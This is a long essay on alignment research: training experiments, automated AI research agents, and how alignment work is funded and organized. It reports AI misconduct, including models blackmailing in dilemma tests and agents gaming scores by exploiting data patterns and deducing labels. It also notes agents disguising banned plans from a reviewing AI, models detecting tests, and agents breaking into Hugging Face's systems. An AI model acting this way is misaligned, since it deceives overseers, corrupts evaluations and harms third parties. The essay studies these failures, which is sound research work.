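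An agency that had set a target for these three tests would have declared success. But training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

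Training worked better on quite different examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, so the model never had to choose whether to misbehave. About 3 million tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) of these examples improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehavior rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

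In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.

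The dilemma tests were therefore informative as long as nobody trained on cases like them. Even then, the researchers may have favored training sets that happened to suit those tests, because they tried many sets and watched the scores as they went. The audit is better evidence that the advice carried over, though Anthropic ran that too, and it covered a limited range of failures.

Other results suggest caution about how far good behavior extends. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, a change that shouldn't matter. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often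 generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice training, which Anthropic achieved after trying several approaches that worked less well.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases. Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to detect this suspicion because, according to Lindsey, this model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

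### AI agents that pursue a score

AI agents can work continuously on an alignment problem that has a numerical score, and several organizations are betting on this approach. Experiments with these agents also show what happens to a target when very persistent researchers pursue it.

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. A small, weak model acts as the teacher and labels training examples, with many mistakes. A larger model, the student, has to learn to do better than its teacher. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

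(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75 percent scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. They also did better when the researchers assigned each one a different direction. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon crowded into a few approaches. Such crowding is a familiar argument for deliberately funding parallel approaches.

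The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the teacher.
- In a programming task, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually right. They also simply ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- They trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and kept the luckiest.
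- They changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and used the change in score to deduce the correct label.

Although running a program to see whether it works is good engineering, it defeated the purpose of this experiment, which stands in for a future in which people have no such check. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked some of them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

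A hidden test might not have caught the problem, because on the mathematics and programming tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on harder questions that the researchers had set aside. Wen and colleagues therefore relied on the chat task for their main result. They then tried two of the methods that the agents had found on the chat task on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics.

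The researchers also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved performance by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgments badly and that a better attempt might work, but they hadn't tested this. An agency that had paid for the score of 0.97 would still have received little it could use.

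### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

A later experiment had much stronger safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude agents try to fix ten failures, one at a time, including deception, flattery, invented facts and invasions of privacy. Each attempt involved training a small model for about 30 minutes, and a team could continue for up to 48 hours.

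The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the questions, and they didn't know that a further benchmark existed. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean (for three benchmarks, the cube root of the product), so the agents couldn't do well by neglecting a benchmark. A method that closed 80, 80 and 0 percent of the distance on three benchmarks would get zero, while one that closed 40 percent on each would get 40. With an ordinary average, the first method would have won by 53 to 40.

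For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, these methods reduced misbehavior in conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that invents new situations to provoke a particular failure. When the researchers had agents work toward only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This suggests that a target based on several different tests of the same failure is much harder to meet superficially than a target based on one.

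The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a confirmed case of cheating. But the 2.4 percent leaves out any cheating they missed, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

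The best agent method also beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150, so the comparison is weak evidence about who has better ideas. It does show that agents can supply many usable ideas cheaply. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

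The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this safeguard could miss smaller losses. On a test of following instructions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in 1,000. The agents probably gave up some usefulness that the rules didn't make them protect, as the multitask model would predict.

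The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of work, using only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. But in this case Sonnet 5 worked directly toward the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check on the result.

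The hidden benchmarks are stronger evidence the more they differ from the tasks the agents worked on. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a program to recognize forks. Most tests are like showing the program a new fork of a similar design. A much harder test would be a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table. Some of Chen's hidden benchmarks differed from the agents' tasks more than others did. For hidden malicious instructions, the agents worked on text tasks, while the hidden benchmark had the model use software tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of new games from a collection the agents had already worked on. None of these differences was as large as the one between a small chatbot and a system with real authority over people's affairs.

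The experiment supports the pragmatists on failures that people already know how to measure. Researchers can set a target for these, test it in several ways, hide one of the tests, and expect some of the improvement to carry over. The experiment doesn't resolve Hubinger's worry about later systems, because nobody can write a benchmark for a failure they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as a limitation, and they didn't check whether their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous on problems that people are bad at judging, because people would miss an agent's mistakes.

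### What mathematicians can check

AI agents have gone much further in mathematics. Live Science reported that in September 2026 about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns short paths along the edges of many-sided shapes. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in the field.

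Both results passed a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The agents could try as many arguments as they liked because, unless it has a bug, the checker rejects a wrong argument however persuasive it looks. Human reviewers can't offer the same assurance. When the company Axiom Math had agents write a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, they found errors in the published arguments, though most were minor.

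With an ordinary benchmark, more attempts make the winning score less trustworthy, because the best of many useless methods can look good by luck. Testing on fresh questions would expose this luck, but not a method that works in tests and fails in the situations people care about.

Mathematicians still have to decide what to prove. OpenAI's proof about fluids allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof without such a force, which established a different theorem and needed its own argument. A checker could confirm both proofs but couldn't determine which theorem was more worth having. In alignment, most of the difficulty is in stating what to prove. Nobody can yet express "this system will do what people intend" precisely enough for a program to check, and it is partly a claim about situations that haven't happened.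 Researchers can prove narrower results, such as the theorem that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee an honest model, but these more often expose a method's weaknesses than show that a system can be trusted.

Wen and colleagues think a general solution to their teacher-and-student problem would help agents work on alignment questions that have no score, because people could then train a strong model to judge work they can't judge well themselves. But researchers could test whether a solution was general only on problems with known answers, such as which chatbot reply people prefer, and would then have to rely on it where nobody knows the answer. The agents' method gave no measurable benefit when Wen and colleagues moved it from small models to Claude Sonnet 4, even on a task with known answers.

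## How has alignment research been organized so far, and with what results?

OpenAI's Superalignment team devised the problem of a weak teacher and a stronger student that Wen and colleagues later gave to their Claude agents. The team published its main paper on the problem in December 2023, and OpenAI closed the team five months later. Several large efforts have since started outside the AI companies. The British agency ARIA runs the Safeguarded AI program, the UK AI Security Institute set up a grant fund called the Alignment Project, and a new nonprofit called Resolution received a $160 million grant in 2026.

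| | Who picks the problems | Who judges progress | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Senior researchers, toward a goal the company had announced | Company leaders | Company leaders, every quarter |
| Safeguarded AI | A program director | The program director | The program director and ARIA's chief executive |
| Alignment Project | Applicants | Expert reviewers, before the award | The funders, by not holding another round |
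| Resolution | Its own researchers | Its own researchers and its donor | The donor |

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It used "superintelligence" to mean AI smarter than all humans combined, and it admitted that it had no way to control such a system. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which grew to about 25 people. OpenAI promised them "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

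Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to that amount. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

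One source said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year with most of the total in the fourth. The team lasted only ten months, so under the last reading OpenAI could have given it a twentieth of what the first required and still said it was on schedule. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later quadrupled, 20 percent of the old amount would be 5 percent of the new one.

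In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, because it had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for more. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that Sutskever's influence had not been enough to prevent it. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams.

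The December 2023 paper was the team's best-known result. The researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2, released in 2019, label training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model, though not as well as it would have with correct labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement over the weaker model. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run this experiment on GPT-4, so the result was partly due to doing the research inside the company. Other researchers have since run smaller versions on models that anyone can download.

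Work on the plan also continued after the team ended. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who were both coauthors of the paper, went to Anthropic. Kirchner later worked on the August 2026 study in which teams of Claude agents reduced ten kinds of misbehavior, which is close to what OpenAI had proposed in 2023. The agents could do this mainly because companies had, for other reasons, made models much more capable. Superalignment may have led to such experiments sooner by giving people a clear problem and some practice at it, but nobody can say how much sooner.

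The team lasted less than a year, so nobody can tell whether it would have met its four-year goal. Its early end is easier to attribute to the design. The executives who had promised the computing power were also responsible for products that needed the same chips, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. By giving a team with a four-year goal a quarterly budget, OpenAI acted roughly like the funder in Manso's model that can't commit beyond one period.

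After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop". John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI still does alignment research itself, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that much of this work should be closely connected to building and releasing models. That connection should help researchers find failures in current products, but it gives less protection to research that won't help the next product, which is the kind Superalignment was set up to do.

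### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA follows the ARPA model and calls its program managers programme directors. One of them, David Dalrymple, designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. He wanted to keep very capable AI systems inside a secure facility and release only narrower products that came with a mathematical guarantee. For example, an AI system might design software to balance supply and demand on a power grid. Engineers would describe the grid mathematically and state the limits it must stay within. The AI system would have to prove that its software kept the grid within those limits. A simple program could check the proof, so people could use the software without trusting the system that wrote it.

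The program had three parts: tools for writing the descriptions and proofs, machine learning research to get advanced AI to use the tools, and trials in particular industries. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organization for all the machine learning research through the end of 2027. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), excluded for-profit companies and universities because the agency didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. A company could apply only by creating a separate nonprofit with its own board. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. They had to explain how they would stop anyone from later changing the organization's essential features, whereas Superalignment had no protection against such changes.

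ARIA also asked applicants to propose a measure for each technical objective and to record how well existing tools did on it. Applicants then had to predict how each measure would change over two years, given both their own work and general progress in AI. Funders rarely try, as ARIA did here, to estimate the counterfactual before spending the money.

Before ARIA had chosen anyone, Dalrymple concluded that a dedicated team would add little. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the program needed would "come online soon by default". Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. The agency's chief technology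 officer asked whether they could stop right away, and the chief executive agreed during a call.

In 2026 ARIA also canceled the next round of industry trials and moved that part of the program toward cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI* explains that ARIA had assumed companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and that it now considered this assumption false. Under a revised plan from May 2026, large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct, and the program shows what they can do on systems that attackers would want to break into. ARIA invited some teams to build and verify such systems and others to attack them. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Trials already under way could finish, including one on drug supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people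 in the industry.

A supporter could say the ARPA model worked as intended, because ARIA avoided committing £18 million to something companies were about to produce anyway. A panel of peer reviewers would probably have scored the proposals and funded the best one, because nobody would have asked them whether to fund any. Dalrymple's forecast also looks accurate so far. Within a year, general-purpose agents were writing computer-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. The move to cybersecurity also follows from the failed assumption, because better software for power and water systems can protect people from a dangerous model that criminals can download, while a secure facility can't.

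A critic could point out that each change brought the program closer to something easy to demonstrate. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a firewall, a program that controls what traffic can enter a network. Engineers can state precisely what a firewall should block, and attackers can test it. One reason Dalrymple gave for the change was that feedback is faster in information technology. But a proof about a firewall doesn't show whether the AI system that wrote the firewall would do what people intend on a task nobody can specify. That is the harder part of alignment, and the revised program does less to address it.

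The argument that companies would develop these abilities anyway also doesn't extend to the institution ARIA wanted. AI companies want models that write correct code, so they had good reason to develop that ability without ARIA, but they had no comparable reason to create an independent nonprofit with strict security and a board accountable only to its mission. When ARIA canceled the award, it gave up that institution as well as the research.

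On the available evidence, the cancellation looks like useful flexibility, while the turn to cybersecurity could still prove to be drift. That will depend on whether the tools later work in areas where the requirements are hard to write down. ARIA still lists the design of clinical trials as a possible use, which would be a much better test than a firewall. Both changes also had a downside that ARIA says little about in its own accounts. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and get conditional promises of money from other funders. People who did that for a canceled award may be slower to respond to the next call.

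### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute took a more conventional approach in July 2025, when it invited researchers from any field to propose alignment projects. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board chose among the full proposals.

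The institute announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, by which time the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. That is about £450,000 per project, and about one application in 13 succeeded. The winners came from only eight countries. They included:

- a group of economists, among them Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and how a system's behavior might depend on what it is built to remember or forget
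- two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another part checks them

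Most of these researchers are applying methods they know well, as Myers's study of funding calls would predict. A £450,000 grant can pay an economist to find out whether economics is useful for alignment, but it won't turn the economist into a machine learning engineer. If alignment researchers share a mistaken assumption, people who learned their methods in other fields may be less likely to share it.

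OpenAI gave a similar reason when it contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). It argued that someone should support ideas that would still matter if the leading methods stop working, and that outside groups are better placed to pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. OpenAI also said it had no influence on which projects the fund chose. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are funders too, so AI companies have a large presence in a fund for independent research. Other overlaps are hard to avoid in such a small field. Bengio, for example, sits on the fund's advisory board.

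It is too early to credit the fund with any research results, since most projects had been running for less than a year by the end of 2026. Many scientists applied, so many are willing to work on alignment if someone pays them, but the number of applications doesn't measure the quality of their ideas. Uncertainty about later rounds is already a problem, because researchers who move into alignment from other fields need to know whether they can get funding to continue. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's February press release, said a second round would open that summer. The fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, later said that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

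### Resolution and its $160 million

Resolution, originally called Sequent, started in June 2026. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at several AI companies and at the UK AI Security Institute. A month later, it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, so Resolution's grant is more than four times the combined funding for those 60 projects.

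Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a plan to bring strong theorists and experimenters together in one place, pay them well above the usual nonprofit or academic salary, and give them plenty of computing power. AI systems will do part of the reasoning, which Resolution thinks became practical only recently, when the best models began to make real progress on theoretical problems. Theory also gives AI agents more ways to check their work than trying to raise a score does. The plan resembles Bell's semiconductor group more than a focused research organization, because the researchers don't have to name a product in advance.

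Resolution can count on $108 million. Another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. None of the money depends on reaching a research result by a certain date. That seems sensible for theoretical work, where a year without a breakthrough is weak evidence of whether one is coming, but it gives the donor few formal occasions to ask whether the research is going well. Resolution also says it would be worthwhile to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Such a finding could be very valuable, but an organization that counts both a solution and a convincing obstacle as progress will rarely have to admit failure.

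Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to make its first awards. The speed can fairly be credited to the design, because Resolution had to persuade only one funder, but its research can't be judged yet. Relying on one funder also leaves Resolution exposed if that funder changes its mind, and Resolution says it hopes to raise money from several sources later.

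Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that any of these designs will be enough. He debated Irving in August 2026, and they began by measuring how far they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligence is beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signaled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, comparing funds and nonprofits matters less than whether anyone builds superintelligence in the meantime.

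### The people who choose the grants

Philanthropists have paid for much of the alignment research outside companies, and a small number of people make most of the funding decisions. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. Besides reading applications, grantmakers sometimes decide that an organization ought to exist and look for someone to start it, much as an ARPA-E program manager looks for neglected technologies.

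At $1 billion a year, each grantmaker would be responsible for between $17 million and $33 million. DARPA's 100 or so program managers handled about $30 million each in 2018, so these amounts would not be unusual. But a DARPA manager usually concentrates on one program, while a grantmaker who covers many subjects has less time for each. After the money has gone out, the grantmaker can often do little except decline to renew the grant.

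The shortage of staff has affected which research gets money. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending on alignment for a year or two. He also wrote that he was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Better grantmakers could fix the first problem, but the second requires more researchers with good ideas, who take years to train. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, an open call for technical safety research, was one way to look for projects its staff had missed.

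More money is likely to arrive. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). The pledge covers far more than alignment. By comparison, the AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research on the safety of advanced models, gave its latest 11 grantees a total of just over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

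New organizations are also appearing to use the money, including the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by researchers from cryptography and related fields. They argue that testing can find failures but can't rule out a whole class of them. Cryptographers faced a similar problem when the idea of a secure code was still vague, and they made progress by defining security precisely and proving which methods achieved it. RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety, and to show where safety is impossible. The analogy is promising, but cryptographers can define security as a contest between two parties with known powers, and nobody has a similar definition of what people intend.

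### Inside the companies or outside

Researchers at AI companies have run most of the experiments on how training affects a model's behavior. Because Anthropic's researchers could retrain Claude and knew how it had been trained before, they could test whether training it on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail. Outsiders can run such experiments on models that anyone can download, but those are usually less capable. They can also test a company's models, but testing before release, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5.2, requires permission. So a count of published results would favor company teams even if they were no better organized than anyone else.

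Some alignment jobs exist only inside the companies that train the models. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help decide what character Claude should have and what its constitution should say (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Anthropic's experiments suggest that such documents change how a model behaves, but an outsider who wrote a better constitution couldn't train Claude on it.

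Access matters much less for theory. Researchers could prove without any computing power that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee an honest model. OpenAI itself accepts that companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research. Other work needs a moderate amount of computing power. Resolution's budget covers small and medium experiments but no large training runs, so its researchers may miss problems that appear only in the biggest models. Working at a company doesn't guarantee computing power either, as the Superalignment team discovered.

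Most company researchers also own shares or expect to receive some, so a finding that delays a profitable model could cost them money. According to Kahn, when Superalignment ended, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticize it or risk losing their shares. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change it. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). The letter gives only their side, but colleagues may become more cautious whichever side is right.

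Independent researchers also have conflicts of interest. Resolution depends on one donor and expects a great deal of new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If that happens, many independent groups will rely on donors whose wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Even if those donors sincerely care about safety, a group that wanted to recommend halting AI development would have a reason to hesitate.

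### Bengio's call to leave

The debate over where to work became much more heated in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Hubinger, one of them, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*).

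David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterward and argued that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Then on October 8 Bengio published an open letter to researchers at the leading companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio*). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because that work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but he asks those who put safety first to leave, and says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people.

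Bengio is also recruiting. LawZero had just received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and he says there is a plan to secure billions more. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, gives the main objections to his approach. Critics doubt that LawZero's design would be as technically solid in practice as on paper. They also think the leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that it could arrive too late to matter. If they are right, researchers who leave Anthropic for LawZero may do safer work but see it go unused.

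Some of the arguments for staying were public before Bengio wrote. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton shares Bengio's view that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, but chose a different kind of job outside the companies. He was about to join METR to check on them, because he doubts that governments will agree to slow AI down while outsiders can't see what is happening inside them.

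The worry that a safety researcher who leaves a company will be replaced by someone worse is a weaker reason to stay than it seems. Suppose the researcher's work at the company is worth 10 units a year, and the company could hire someone whose work would be worth 7. If the researcher leaves, safety research at the company loses 3 units, not 10, so leaving would be worthwhile even if the researcher could do only 4 units of work outside. The argument for staying is stronger when the researcher influences decisions, such as whether to delay a release, and a successor would give in to pressure more easily. It is also stronger if many people leave at once, because the company would run out of good replacements.

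Nobody has the figures to settle this for a real person, and the departures so far are poor evidence. Leike left OpenAI for another AI company, so his later career doesn't show what an alignment researcher can achieve outside one. The case for independence is clearest in jobs where a company would otherwise judge itself. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR published its own investigation. OpenAI's engineers probably knew more about those agents than anyone at METR, but readers had less reason to trust a report that only OpenAI had written.
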